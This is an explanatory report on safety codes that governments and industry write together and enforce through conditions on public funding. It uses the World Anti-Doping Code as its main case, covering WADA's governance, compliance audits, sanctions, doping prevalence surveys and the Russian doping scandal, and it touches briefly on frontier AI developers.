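# Safety codes written jointly by industry and government and enforced through conditions on public funding

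## How a safety code can be tied to public money

Article 11 of UNESCO's *International Convention Against Doping in Sport* (2005) requires governments, where appropriate, to "withhold some or all financial or other sport-related support from any sports organization" that does not comply with the World Anti-Doping Code. The Code, the common rulebook on banned drugs in sport, comes from the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA). WADA is a Swiss private-law foundation that governments and the sports movement fund and run together, as Pavot explained in a lecture for the United Nations. A sports federation that wants state money therefore has to follow rules that governments and sports bodies agreed on together.

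Hospitals, biological laboratories, private security firms and defence contractors work under similar arrangements. The full arrangement has three parts. The first is a joint safety code, a single written set of safety rules that private bodies and governments both help to write and both accept. An organisation that formally accepts the code is a signatory. The second is a funding condition, a rule that an organisation must meet to receive or keep public money. The third is a check, because a funder cannot apply the condition without knowing who follows the code. The weakest check is a self-declaration, in which the organisation states that it complies and nobody outside checks the claim. An independent assessment, by a body that the organisation does not control, costs more but is harder to fool.

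### Who writes the code

"Jointly written" can mean different degrees of sharing. Governments and private bodies may have equal votes in the organisation that issues the text. WADA is the usual example, and Casini, in *Global Hybrid Public-Private Bodies*, treats it as emblematic of a new kind of part-public, part-private body that makes global rules.

Elsewhere a private body writes the text and the government adopts it. The US Office of Management and Budget's *Circular No. A-119* (2016) directs federal agencies to use standards from private "voluntary consensus" bodies instead of government-written ones, unless the law forbids it or the private standard is impractical. An agency that chooses its own text must file a report explaining why. To qualify, the private body must have an open process that no single interest dominates, with due process and a way to appeal, and it must reach general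 agreement, though not unanimity. The government influences such a code through its representatives on the committees and its power to adopt the result in whole, in part or not at all.

The government can also draft a code and then negotiate it with industry. *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) recounts how industry objections narrowed the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, the Pentagon's cybersecurity scheme for its contractors, and slowed its rollout for years. Whether such a code counts as joint depends on how much industry changed it and whether industry accepts the result. A practical test for any of these codes is who can amend the text without the other side's consent.

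### How it differs from a law, a pledge and a trade association's rules

An organisation can avoid a funding condition by declining the money, but it cannot avoid a statute with fines that way. Huberfeld and Lawrence (2026), in *The Missing Constitutional Law of Executive Conditions*, give the example of people who love their old gas-guzzling cars. They may feel slighted by a subsidy for replacing them, but they would presumably like a ban even less.

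A condition on funding is milder than a legal ban but sometimes achieves more. In 1963 a US federal appeals court held that the Constitution prohibited racial segregation in federally funded hospitals, but segregation remained common across the South. In 1965 non-discrimination became a condition of payment under Medicare, the new federal insurance for older people. Huberfeld and Lawrence write that most hospitals desegregated within months.

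A company can drop out of a purely voluntary pledge without losing public funds. One such pledge is the one-page accord on the risks of advanced AI that President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. The companies promised internal controls, an internal team to test them, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee both. The accord sets no penalties and names no agency to supervise it, according to the National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by the end of December.

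An industry code that only members enforce is weak in its penalties, even if its text is detailed and inspections are regular. A trade association can usually do little worse than expel a firm, and the members who vote on expulsion are often the firm's competitors, customers or friends. Tying public money to the code lets a funder outside the industry penalize a firm by withdrawing that money.

### What the money can be

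Grants are the most familiar form of public support. The US legal definition of a grant, which Pasachoff (2014) cites in *Agency Enforcement of Spending Clause Statutes*, includes property provided instead of money. A state can let a company use public land or give it time on a government supercomputer. It can also buy things under contract, reimburse a hospital for each patient it treats, or lend below the market rate.

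The form of funding affects how much an organisation stands to lose. If a company would spend 9 million to fulfil a contract worth 10 million, cancellation costs it roughly the 1 million of profit, plus whatever it has already spent on the work. A borrower with a subsidised loan of 100 million, at two percentage points below the market rate, would pay about 2 million a year more if it had to borrow elsewhere. A research institute that depends on grants may lose nearly the full amount of a cancelled grant.

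A government can set an eligibility floor, which excludes bidders who do not meet a minimum requirement. It can also use a softer condition, an evaluation preference, which gives a scoring advantage to bidders who meet a standard that it does not require. Tillipman thinks the preference is often more powerful at first, because firms change their behaviour before anyone has announced a mandate.

### When compliance pays

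Economists usually model a firm's decision to obey a rule as a gamble. Heyes (1998), in *Making Things Stick*, sets out the standard version, which derives from Gary Becker's work of 1968. A firm that cares only about profit, and does not mind risk, complies if compliance costs no more than the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection. With public money it helps to split that chance in two, because the people who find a breach and the people who stop the payments often work for different organisations. The condition for compliance then becomes:

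C < p × q × L

C is the cost of complying, p the chance that someone finds the breach, q the chance that the funder then acts, and L the money lost.

Suppose that compliance costs 2 million and that 10 million of funding depends on it. If the probability that inspectors catch a breach (p) is 0.5 and the probability that the funding is then withdrawn (q) is 0.6, the expected loss from a breach is 0.5 × 0.6 × 10 million, or 3 million, so complying is cheaper than breaching. If q falls to 0.2 and nothing else changes, the expected loss falls to 1 million and breaching is cheaper. The break-even value of q is 0.4. With q at 0.2, even if inspectors caught every breach, the expected loss would only rise to 2 million, the same as the cost of compliance.

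Neither probability can exceed 1, so the expected loss can never exceed L. Unlike a legislature, which can raise a fine, a funder can threaten an organisation only with the loss of the money it provides, and an organisation whose compliance costs exceed that amount will hand the money back. Money at stake therefore has to mean the public money an organisation would lose if found in breach, compared with both its compliance costs and its total income. The formula leaves out total income because it assumes indifference to risk. In practice, an organisation that gets most of its budget from the state will be less willing to risk losing it than a company for which the same sum is a tiny share of income.

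Good evidence that the size of L matters comes from another field, school desegregation. After the Civil Rights Act of 1964, school districts in the American South had to begin desegregating to receive federal funds, and in 1965 a new programme, Title I, made those funds large. A district's grant depended on its number of poor children multiplied by half its state's average spending per pupil, so two equally poor districts in different states had different sums at risk. Cascio, Gordon and colleagues (2009) used these differences in *Paying for Progress* and found that for every extra $100 per pupil at risk, in 2007 dollars, the probability that a district had less than 2 percent of its black pupils in desegregated schools fell by over 8 percentage points.

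However, the districts that moved went only to between 2 and 6 percent, just enough to keep the money. Cascio and colleagues estimate that getting an average district past the token level would have taken about $1,200 per pupil, or 72 percent of what Southern districts were spending on each pupil in the early 1960s. Organisations under a funding condition will probably aim for the threshold that releases the payment, so where that threshold is set matters about as much as the sum.

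In many programmes q is the weak point. Pasachoff quotes a 1937 study of American grants that called the power to withhold them a "formidable weapon" that officials rarely used, and cut-offs were still rare when Pasachoff wrote. Scholars give four reasons: a cut-off hurts the people the grant should help; federal agencies hesitate to take money from states; grant offices exist to hand money out, and lack the staff and the motive to take it back; and politicians intervene.

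Pasachoff argues that these explanations are much weaker than they look. The people a grant serves may end up better off if the threat brings their own provider, and others who are watching, into line. Holding a state to an agreement it signed arguably respects its independence. On this view, a funder may seldom need to carry out a threat that recipients believe, so the formula should use the value of q that the organisation itself expects. Pasachoff was writing about state and local governments. States' rights are not a concern with a private company, but the concern about beneficiaries could be greater if the government depends on that company's product.

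Official figures overstate compliance. Heyes cites a 1979 study by the US General Accounting Office of plants that the Environmental Protection Agency had listed as meeting air pollution limits; only 3 percent of them actually did. Published compliance rates can rise when inspectors do less, because they find fewer breaches. Heyes also reports work by Livernois and McKenna showing that where firms report their own emissions, higher pollution fines can increase pollution, because the fines weaken the incentive to report honestly.

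The size of a penalty matters, and so does how quickly it grows with the violation. Heyes explains that how far a firm goes, once it has decided to break a rule, depends on that rate of growth. A funder that can only stop all payments gives a serious violator no reason to hold back, and will be reluctant to act on a minor breach. Graded sanctions, which rise in steps from a deadline for correction to full loss of funding, address both problems. Under the US grant rules in eCFR's *Remedies for noncompliance*, an agency can begin by attaching specific conditions to an award. If those cannot fix the breach, it can hold back payments until the recipient corrects the problem, refuse to cover particular costs, end the award, or start proceedings to debar the recipient.

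This reasoning assumes that organisations decide by weighing costs and benefits, which is only partly true. Scholz (1997) notes that safety improved in American plants after inspectors imposed penalties, but that the size of the penalty had little effect. If the plants had only been weighing costs and benefits, larger penalties should have had more effect. Perhaps the penalty drew managers' attention to something they had neglected. The condition is best used as a rough guide. It can identify arrangements in which breach is plainly cheaper than compliance, but it is little help in close cases.

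### Why governments take this route

Private bodies often know more about a hazard than a ministry does. The aims of *Circular No. A-119* include relying on private expertise and saving the government the cost of developing its own standards. Private bodies can also revise a text faster than a legislature can. According to *International Convention against Doping in Sport*, a summary by the German bioethics centre DRZE, changes to WADA's list of prohibited substances enter the UNESCO convention automatically unless states object.

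Another attraction of a shared code is that it can apply wherever its signatories operate, whereas one country's statute generally loses force at the border. Pavot counts 192 states that have joined the anti-doping treaty. Contracts extend a government's reach through flow-down terms, which a supplier must also impose on its own suppliers. Tillipman describes a 2026 US Department of Energy clause on AI systems that flows down to subcontractors at every tier, so a company may have to follow the department's requirements without having signed anything with the department.

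Finally, a government may not need a new law. States can meet their duties under the anti-doping treaty through legislation, policies or administrative practices. FedRAMP, the US programme for approving cloud computing services, began as guidance from the Office of Management and Budget and soon became a practical requirement for selling to agencies, before Congress wrote it into law. US funding conditions can also cover matters other than how the recipient spends the money, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Funding Conditions*.

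The limits on funding conditions have lately become contentious. In 2013 the US Supreme Court struck down a rule that required groups receiving HIV/AIDS funds to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Court held that the government could define what its programme paid for but could not use the money to control speech outside it. Since 2025 the Trump administration has imposed or threatened conditions on universities, law firms and grant recipients without new legislation, and scores of lawsuits have followed. Huberfeld and Lawrence object that such conditions can be targeted, short-lived and secret, with no debate beforehand. That objection applies less to a published code that recipients helped to write, provided the funder requires only what the code contains.

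Frontier AI developers are the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. They know their systems better than any government does, they operate across borders, and their products change within months, so the usual reasons for choosing a joint code apply to them. Tillipman observes that the major ones already sell to the US government. However, estimating L for them requires comparing that public income with what private customers and investors pay them.

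## The World Anti-Doping Code: who writes it and how public funding backs it

Before 1999 sport had no common rules on doping. *The International Legal Framework for Fighting Doping in Sport* (Pavot, 2025) describes how separate rules developed piecemeal. The International Olympic Committee (IOC), the private body that owns the Olympic Games, began testing in 1967 in response to the deaths of two cyclists in competition. The international federations, private bodies that each govern one sport worldwide, adopted their own rules, often more to protect the image of their sport than the athletes.

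Governments did not fill the gap, and during the Cold War some ran doping programmes themselves. The Council of Europe agreed the first anti-doping treaty in 1989, a year after the sprinter Ben Johnson tested positive at the Seoul Olympics, but the treaty was regional and did not include the federations. Cycling federations decided who could race, but only governments could search a team's cars.

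The 1998 Tour de France exposed how much doping the federations had missed. Shortly before the start, French customs officers stopped a Festina team car and found hundreds of doses of banned drugs. Pavot calls the result an unprecedented crisis of confidence. Under pressure from governments, the press and the public, the IOC called a world conference in Lausanne in 1999, which led to the creation of WADA that November.

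### Two halves of one board

Governments and the Olympic movement have equal representation on WADA's board and contribute equally to its budget. Sports bodies had access to athletes and could ban them from competition, while governments had police, customs and tax money, so neither could run the system alone. Equal funding also gives each side leverage over the other, since either can leave the agency short of money by withholding its share.

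Neither governments nor sport can amend the World Anti-Doping Code without the other's consent. WADA's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code* (2026) requires amendments to win the support of two-thirds of the Foundation Board, WADA's highest body, as well as a majority of the voting members from sport and a majority of those from government. For example, if the board had 20 members from each side and all of them voted, two-thirds would be 27 votes. Sport could reach that with only seven government members, but the amendment would still fail unless at least 11 government members supported it.

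WADA itself drafts the Code, though. The Code makes the agency responsible for proposing amendments and consulting athletes, governments and sports bodies on them. Pavot reports complaints that athletes, researchers and civil society have too little influence in those consultations.

### How the text changes

The Code is the top layer of a larger set of documents. Below it are the International Standards, on matters such as testing, laboratories and data protection, and then Technical Documents and Technical Letters. All of these are mandatory, while the guidelines and templates at the bottom are optional.

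The lower layers are much easier to change. WADA's Executive Committee can revise an International Standard after "reasonable consultation", with no vote of the full board. A Technical Document can take effect on the day WADA publishes it, for example when laboratories need an extra test before they report a positive result. This lets the rules keep up with new drugs and chemistry, but it also lets a small committee decide much of what sports bodies must do. Pavot notes that the whole collection now runs to thousands of pages.

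Every year WADA reissues the Prohibited List of banned substances and methods. A substance qualifies if it meets two of three criteria: a risk to health, a threat to fair competition, and a conflict with the spirit of sport. Pavot finds this test weak. In 2018 the European Court of Human Rights accepted the intrusion on athletes' rights because it protected health, yet a substance can be listed without being a health risk.

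The Code itself is revised less often. WADA adopted the first edition in 2003, and full revisions took effect in 2009, 2015 and 2021. WADA also made smaller amendments between editions, including one in April 2018 that tightened the rules on compliance after the Russian doping scandal. The next full edition takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will run until 2033, according to The Korea Times (2025).

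For the 2027 edition, WADA first put a set of concepts out for comment. Its *2027 Code & IS Update Process* lists nine, among them the use of data and the independence of national anti-doping agencies. One of the nine, on breaches that an organisation can no longer correct, led to no change in the Code. Some changes came instead from proposals that sports bodies and governments made during the process. WADA then published proposed final drafts ahead of a world conference in Busan, South Korea, in the first week of December 2025. Athletes and about 1,500 representatives of sport, governments, laboratories and the press attended, according to the Council of Europe's *World anti-doping code 2027 and international standards adopted in Busan*.

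Sport Integrity Australia, the Australian government's agency for the field, records that the Foundation Board approved the Code and the Executive Committee approved the Standards on 5 December. World Bowls' *WADA publishes final versions of 2027 World Anti-Doping Code* describes the later edits as technical changes that did not alter the meaning. Sports bodies had almost 13 months from the approval to rewrite their own rules. They must copy the central articles, such as the list of violations and the scale of bans, without substantive change. Elsewhere they have some freedom in how they carry out the Code's principles.

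### From a private rulebook to a duty on states

The Code's signatories are national anti-doping agencies and sports organisations, including the IOC, the international federations, the national Olympic committees and the organisers of major events. Governments do not sign it, because most cannot legally be parties to a private document. The Code therefore sets out only "expectations" of them, for instance that they let testers into the country and leave their national agency to make its own decisions.

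Governments committed themselves separately. In March 2003 they began signing the Copenhagen Declaration, a political statement of support, and in 2005 they adopted the UNESCO convention. Article 3 commits states to adopting measures "consistent with the principles of the Code". Article 4 commits them to those principles as the basis for their domestic measures, but also provides that the Code is attached for information only and is not part of the treaty.

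Pavot reads the convention as obliging states to recognise and implement the Code, but the convention's wording is looser than that. A state that follows the Code's principles but departs from a detail has probably not broken the treaty. The Prohibited List binds states more tightly than the rules on testing, because it is an annex and Article 4 makes the annexes an integral part of the convention.

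The treaty defines the Code as the text that WADA adopted on 5 March 2003, which WADA has since replaced several times. On a strict reading, the treaty duties that mention the Code might not cover its later editions. A government can avoid this question by naming the current edition in its own funding rules.

Article 11 gives states three duties concerning money. They are to help pay for testing, either directly or by counting its cost when they set a sports body's grant. They are to take steps to withhold sport-related financial support from athletes and support staff for as long as they are suspended. They are also to withhold "some or all" support from sports organisations and anti-doping agencies that breach the Code.

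All three duties apply only "where appropriate", so a government can decide against a cut or choose how deeply to cut. Some leeway is sensible because a national anti-doping agency may fail to comply for lack of money, and stopping its grant would make the testing worse. The first part of Article 11 supports funding such an agency, while the third supports cutting it off. But "where appropriate" also gives an excuse to a government that does not want to punish its own sports bodies.

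Article 15 is weaker still. States "support the principle" that public authorities and the Olympic movement should fund WADA's core budget equally. The article sets no amounts and no penalty for a state that does not pay, as became clear when the United States left its dues unpaid.

Nobody can force a state to apply Article 11 either. States report on their measures every two years to a conference of all the parties, which reviews the reports and makes recommendations. Pavot calls the mechanism essentially consultative and notes that several attempts to revise the convention since 2014 have failed. In the formula for when compliance is worthwhile, the treaty does little to raise q, the chance that the funder acts. But if a sports body protests, a ministry that is willing to act can point to an international duty that almost every state has accepted.

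### National funding rules

WADA oversees the Code's signatories, which usually do not include national federations such as those for cycling or athletics. A national federation answers to its international federation, which must make compliance with the Code a condition of membership and enforce it. The rules pass from the worldwide body to its national members, much like flow-down in a contract. Public money, however, tends to go to the national bodies, so the funding condition depends heavily on national arrangements.

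Pavot distinguishes two models. Common-law countries tend to leave anti-doping work to private non-profit organisations, which turn the Code into private rules, while civil-law countries tend to set up quasi-public authorities and write the Code into a law or decree. Under the second model, WADA may find an agency in breach because of a statute that only parliament can change.

Before each new edition of the Code, Sport Integrity Australia, a government agency, works with sports bodies on their anti-doping policies. Under its *2027 World Anti-Doping Code and International Standards*, each sport has to formally adopt the new national policy. The Australian Sports Commission, which distributes federal sports money, puts anti-doping duties into its funding agreements. Similarly, Britain's national anti-doping policy ties money from UK Sport, which funds Olympic and Paralympic programmes, to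 compliance.

The best-known threat to withdraw funding came in 2005, when the Australian federal government used it against the Australian Football League, which was refusing to adopt the Code. The league objected in particular to the Code's penalties for recreational drugs, but it signed up that year. The grant was a small share of the league's income, which came mainly from broadcasting and crowds. Public pressure from ministers probably mattered at least as much as the money, so the case is weak evidence that a modest grant alone can influence a rich organisation.

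### How WADA checks

WADA's *2027 International Standard for Code Compliance by Signatories* sets out the procedure that will apply from January. It starts with a questionnaire, which WADA may send to a signatory at most once every three years. Signatories report on their own compliance, but WADA checks their answers against other evidence, especially the database where they record their tests and decisions. Failing to return a complete and accurate questionnaire is itself a breach.

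WADA also audits some signatories. It chooses them based on risk or intelligence, gives at least a month's notice of a visit, and usually sends its auditors for two or three days. The auditors look for examples of the signatory's work, such as test plans and case files, and note where these differ from what it reported. WADA pays for the audit and publishes the names of the signatories it has audited.

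The audit counts as an independent assessment because no single signatory controls the auditors. Its independence is limited, however, because the Olympic movement, which pays half of WADA's budget and holds half the power on its board, is made up of signatories.

If the auditors find a fault, the deadline for correcting it depends on how serious it is:

- up to three months for a Critical requirement, such as running an effective testing plan;
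- up to six months for a High Priority one, such as training the people who collect samples;
- up to nine months for a General one.

A signatory that misses its deadline gets one more, of no more than three months. After that the case goes to WADA's Compliance Review Committee, which forms its own view of whether there is a breach and how serious it is, then makes a recommendation. WADA's Executive Committee decides, but if it disagrees with the recommendation, it must first send the case back with reasons and wait for the review committee's answer. The standard also requires WADA to publish both the recommendation and the decision within 14 days, so the public could see if the Executive Committee spared a powerful federation against the review committee's advice.

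A signatory with a convincing plan can ask to be put on a watchlist, which gives it four more months, or nine if it needs new rules or legislation. It faces no sanction in the meantime. Otherwise WADA sends a formal notice that names the breach, the proposed sanctions and the conditions for reinstatement. The signatory has 21 days to dispute the notice and must deposit 5,000 Swiss francs, which WADA can waive. If it does nothing, the rules treat it as having admitted the breach.

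Disputes go to the Court of Arbitration for Sport in Lausanne, which the IOC created in 1984. Each side picks one arbitrator, and those two choose the third. WADA has to show that a breach is more likely than not. Disputed sanctions take effect only after the court rules, unless it grants WADA interim measures. A signatory can challenge the award before the Swiss Federal Tribunal, which reviews such decisions only narrowly.

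The protections can delay a sanction by almost 14 months, not counting the time that committees need to meet. A national agency that neglects a Critical duty can take three months under the first deadline, three under the second, four on the watchlist and three weeks to answer the notice. The arbitrators should then normally rule within three months of their appointment. WADA has a fast track for urgent cases involving Critical requirements, such as cases that threaten confidence in a coming event.

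### Money, and exclusion from the Games

The sanctions rise with the seriousness of the breach and with the time it lasts. For a national anti-doping agency, the standard's starting points are roughly these:

| Type of breach | At first | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Loses WADA posts and grants; pays for outside monitoring or supervision | Closer supervision; officials may not sit on other sports bodies' boards | Supervision of all its work |
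| High Priority | Also pays a fine; an outside body may take over its work; the country cannot win the right to host new events | Further fine; officials may not attend championships or the Games | Athletes may not represent the country at championships or the Games |
| Critical | Fine and possible takeover; officials may not attend championships or the Games; limits on hosting | Athletes may not represent the country; no flag or anthem; WADA recommends that governments withhold money | The Olympic movement suspends its recognition |

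WADA or the court can depart from these steps where the facts justify it. Even so, cuts to public funding come surprisingly high on the scale. WADA recommends them only for Critical breaches, and normally only a year after the first sanctions. The recommendation comes at the same step as the exclusion of a country's athletes, so WADA does not first ask governments to reduce a grant as a milder warning. For the agency that used every delay, the recommendation would come nearly 26 months after the fault was first reported.

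The recommendation is also not binding, so a ministry can ignore it. The IOC, by contrast, must carry out a final decision that suspends a federation's IOC funding, because every signatory must give effect to such decisions. But a ministry does not have to wait for a recommendation. The Code lets governments impose extra consequences of their own, and Article 11 of the treaty does not mention any decision by WADA. A government that writes its own conditions into grants can act at the first missed deadline.

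Fines weigh less on large signatories than on small ones. Except in Critical cases, a fine cannot exceed 10 percent of a signatory's annual budgeted spending or 100,000 dollars, whichever is lower. A small agency that spends 500,000 dollars a year can be fined up to 50,000 dollars, a tenth of its budget, while a federation that spends 50 million can be fined at most 100,000 dollars, or 0.2 percent.

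For most sports bodies, exclusion from the Olympic Games is a heavier threat than the loss of a grant. An international federation that stays in breach of a Critical requirement for a year can have its whole sport left out of the Games. Penalties can also reach governments, although they cannot sign the Code. If a country's anti-doping agency is in breach, the ban on its officials can extend to heads of state, ministers, judges and senior police officers. A state that fails to join the UNESCO convention may lose the chance to host events, which may help to explain why so many have joined.

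Exclusion mainly harms athletes who have done nothing wrong, and the review committee must weigh that before it recommends a sanction. WADA's rules also call for a check on whether athletes can show that the breach did not affect them, for instance because another body had tested them properly for long enough. Athletes who can show this may be allowed to compete as neutrals, without their country's name.

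Exclusion from the Olympics has no force against an organisation that does not take part in them. For a signatory outside the Olympic and Paralympic movements, the special penalty is loss of signatory status, with no refund of its fees. A professional league that sends no athletes to the Games has even less to fear from WADA, so enforcement there has to rely mostly on government money and the pressure that comes with it.

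## What the World Anti-Doping Code has achieved

The Code was meant to give all of sport the same rules and thereby reduce doping. Most of sport now has the same rules, but whether doping has fallen is unknown, because nobody measured it worldwide before 2003 in a way that later researchers could repeat.

### The same rules almost everywhere

About 700 sports bodies and anti-doping agencies have signed the Code, and by Pavot's count 192 states have joined the treaty that supports it. Signatories have rewritten their rules to match the Code. WADA reviewed 286 sets of rules and legislation and reported that every signatory had a compliant text by early 2022.

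WADA's reviews in 2019 led signatories to make over 3,000 changes to their practices, according to Sport Resolutions' *WADA publishes inaugural Code Compliance Annual Report*. That year WADA also began to monitor signatories continuously. According to the news site Sports Integrity Initiative, WADA flagged 68 of the 152 signatories it monitored for a closer look. It cleared 25 of those and asked for more information in the other 43 cases, and only 15 formal corrective reports followed.

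Formal findings of non-compliance are rarer still. WADA's *Compliance Annual Report 2021* (2022) lists 53 compliance procedures that year, a record partly due to a pandemic backlog, and five cases of non-compliance. According to Athletics Africa's *WADA adds NADO Kenya to compliance 'watchlist'*, three signatories were non-compliant by late 2025: the national anti-doping agencies of Russia and Sri Lanka, and the international bodybuilding federation.

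Kenya, whose distance runners have a long record of positive tests, came close to being the fourth. WADA audited its national agency in May 2024 and found that it was failing several critical requirements, but did not send formal notice until September 2025. WADA then reported "significant and demonstrable progress" within the three weeks the agency had to reply, so the agency apparently did more in that time than in the year or more after the audit. WADA put Kenya on its watchlist, with a deadline of 2 March 2026, 22 months after the audit.

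Kenya had also responded to such a threat in 2022, when World Athletics, the sport's international federation, was considering a ban on Kenyan runners. The government promised $5 million a year for five years for anti-doping work. Here the threat of exclusion led to a promise of public money, whereas a funding condition uses public money to secure compliance.

Corrective actions show that signatories fixed faults, but a signatory can run a compliant programme and still catch few dopers. *India tops world body's doping numbers again* (Srivastava, 2025) reports that in 2024 India's agency found banned substances in 3.6 percent of its 7,113 samples, and China's in 0.2 percent of 24,214. These percentages alone cannot show whether Indian athletes dope more or India is better at choosing whom to test.

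### What the tests miss

The worldwide share of samples that test positive barely changed between 2022 and 2024. It was 0.77 percent in 2022 and 0.80 percent in 2023 (Athletics Africa, *WADA publishes 2023 Testing Figures Report*), and 0.78 percent in 2024, when laboratories analysed 297,965 samples (Magyar Hírlap, *Dopping 2024*, 2025). Sanctions have risen faster, from 1,375 in 2021 to 2,005 in 2023. Olivier Niggli, WADA's director general, called the increase "a positive sign that the system is catching more violators" (The Sports Examiner, *Doping violations in 2023 rose 20% over '22*).

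Defenders of the system add, plausibly, that tests deter athletes who would otherwise dope, and that those athletes appear in no statistics. But more sanctions could also mean more doping, and starting the comparison in 2021 makes the increase look larger because the pandemic had disrupted testing.

A test detects only what is in the body on the day, and many drugs clear quickly. Researchers have therefore asked athletes directly, using survey designs that hide each person's answer. The best-known attempt began in 2011, when WADA invited researchers to survey athletes at the World Championships in Athletics in Daegu, South Korea, and the Pan-Arab Games in Doha, Qatar. *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes* (Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues, 2023) gives the survey's exact wording.

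Athletes thought of someone whose date of birth they knew. If the birthday fell between the 1st and the 10th of a month, they answered whether that person was born in the first half of the year. Otherwise, they answered whether they had knowingly broken anti-doping rules by using a prohibited substance or method in the past 12 months. The researchers saw only a "yes" or a "no" and could not tell which question it answered.

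They could still estimate the rate for the whole group. About a third of the athletes would get the harmless question, and about half of those would say yes. So:

share of "yes" answers ≈ 1/6 + 2/3 × share of athletes who doped

Survey estimates of doping among athletes were 43.6 percent at the event in Daegu and 57.1 percent at the one in Doha. The survey was designed so that about 17 percent would have answered yes even if nobody had doped, and the Daegu estimate implies that roughly 46 percent did. Biological tests at the same two events were positive in 0.5 and 3.6 percent of cases, according to the review *Erythropoiesis-Targeted Doping in Sports*.

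The results took six years to appear in a journal. The New York Times published some of them in 2013, and a British parliamentary committee released a draft of the article in 2015. The article came out in 2017, after the international athletics federation approved its submission. The delay gave critics reason to think that sports bodies did not want the results known.

The main scientific challenge came in *Hidden figures* (2022), by Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues, members of WADA's own working group on the subject. They point out that people who misunderstand the instructions or tap at random distort the result. If every athlete answered at random, half would say yes and the formula would give a doping rate of 50 percent. A modest amount of careless answering therefore raises the estimate when the true rate is low. They also note that most other surveys of elite athletes gave rates between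 0 and 25 percent.

Petróczi and colleagues analyzed a second set of answers from the same two events, collected with a different survey design. Athletes read five statements, four about birthdays and one admitting to doping, and reported only how many were true. Each birthday statement is true for about half of people, so a group with no dopers should average two, and an average of 2.2 would mean that 20 percent had doped. The estimates were 21.2 percent for Daegu and 10.6 percent for Doha.

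Ulrich and colleagues replied that the actual averages were about 1.8 and 1.95. Even a group with no dopers should have averaged two, so many athletes must have undercounted. Petróczi and colleagues had assumed that some athletes ignored the instructions and picked a low number. Ulrich and colleagues assumed that athletes also lost count, because they had to keep the total in their heads. Under that assumption, the same answers gave doping rates of at least 36.7 and 39.9 percent.

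The Doha athletes had also answered a question about vitamins and other supplements in both formats, which allowed a check on the two methods. The birthday question put supplement use at about 70 percent, in line with other research, while the counting method put it at 8.6 percent, which is hard to believe. This is strong evidence against the lower doping estimates, but it does not establish the exact higher ones, and Ulrich and colleagues themselves now say "at least" 30 percent for Daegu and 45 percent for Doha. Both teams were defending methods they had worked on. But even the lower estimates are about 40 times the rate of positive tests in Daegu and three times the rate in Doha.

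The newest estimate is lower than the 2011 headline figures. *Doping Prevalence in Sport from Indirect Estimation Models* (Sagoe, Cruyff and colleagues, 2026) pooled 34 studies that used designs of this kind. It estimates that 14.1 percent of competitive athletes in samples covering several sports had doped in the past year (plausible range 9 to 21 percent) and that 22.6 percent had ever doped. Most of the studies came from Europe. Fewer than half checked whether participants followed the instructions, and in those that did, about 29 percent of participants had not.

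Direct questions give lower numbers again. *Doping Prevalence among U.S. Elite Athletes Subject to Drug Testing* (Davoren, Rulison and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2020 survey that asked 1,398 American athletes about each type of banned substance in turn. Between 6.5 and 9.2 percent reported using at least one in the past year. Cannabis in competition was the most common, at 4.2 percent. The figure was 2.9 percent for categories that athletes use mainly to dope, such as steroids.

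These figures allow a rough estimate of p, the chance that someone finds a breach. Sagoe and colleagues estimate that 0.6 to 0.7 percent of tested athletes receive a sanction each year. If 14 percent dope, a doping athlete's chance of being caught in a given year is about one in twenty. The American survey, combined with a sanction rate of about 1 percent, gives a chance between one in nine and one in seven. Both estimates are crude, since some sanctions are for accidental doping and the surveys and tests cover different people. Still, a ban of several years deters much less when the chance of being caught is this low.

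The surveys do not show a trend because they used different questions, populations and periods. The 2011 results describe sport eight years after the first Code. *Charting the Scientific Landscape of Indirect Estimation Models in Doping Prevalence Research* warns that people can pick whichever estimate suits their argument. Ulrich and colleagues suggest repeating their survey at a current championship, which would at least show whether doping has changed since 2011.

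### Russia, and the sanctions that mattered

Russia, which had agreed to support the Code, organised the largest known breach of it. In December 2014 the German broadcaster ARD aired a documentary alleging that Russian athletes, coaches, officials and laboratory staff ran a doping system together. According to iNADO's *Independence of the Doping Control Process* (2026), a history by the association of national anti-doping agencies, WADA then set up an independent commission, which published its first report in November 2015. That month WADA declared the Russian anti-doping agency, RUSADA, non-compliant.

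In 2016 Richard McLaren, a Canadian law professor working for WADA, reported that the Moscow laboratory had made positive results disappear on the Russian state's instructions. At the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, staff swapped athletes' dirty urine for clean samples with help from the FSB, Russia's security service. The Russian sports ministry directed the operation.

The funding condition was useless here because the government that should have withheld the money was behind the breach. Only outsiders could impose a penalty, which they could do by restricting access to competitions.

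Sports bodies enforced the Code unevenly against Russia. The international athletics federation suspended Russia from its events. The International Paralympic Committee barred the whole Russian team from the 2016 Games in Rio. The IOC rejected WADA's recommendation to do the same and left the choice to each sport's federation, and Russia lost over 100 athletes from its Olympic team.

WADA reinstated RUSADA in September 2018 on condition that Russia hand over the Moscow laboratory's data by the end of the year. The data arrived in January 2019, and WADA's investigators found that someone had deleted and altered records. In December 2019 WADA imposed a four-year sanction that barred Russia's name, flag and anthem from the Olympics and world championships. Russia appealed, and a year later the Court of Arbitration for Sport upheld the finding of a breach but halved the sanction to two years,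 ending in December 2022.

The sanction was also lighter than it sounds. Russians not linked to the cheating could still compete, and more than 300 of them went to the Tokyo Olympics under the initials of the Russian Olympic Committee, winning 71 medals. Critics said this was effectively a national team. WADA's defenders answer that a total ban would have punished clean athletes for what officials had done.

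The financial penalties were small for a state that had hosted an Olympics. The court ordered RUSADA to pay about $1.3 million towards WADA's investigation, plus a fine of no more than $100,000. A separate case suggests that fines are more effective when backed by a threat of expulsion. In 2020 World Athletics fined the Russian athletics federation $10 million, half of it suspended, after officials helped a high jumper fake an excuse for missed tests. The federation missed the payment deadline, and the sports ministry paid about $6.3 million, including costs, after World Athletics threatened to expel the federation.

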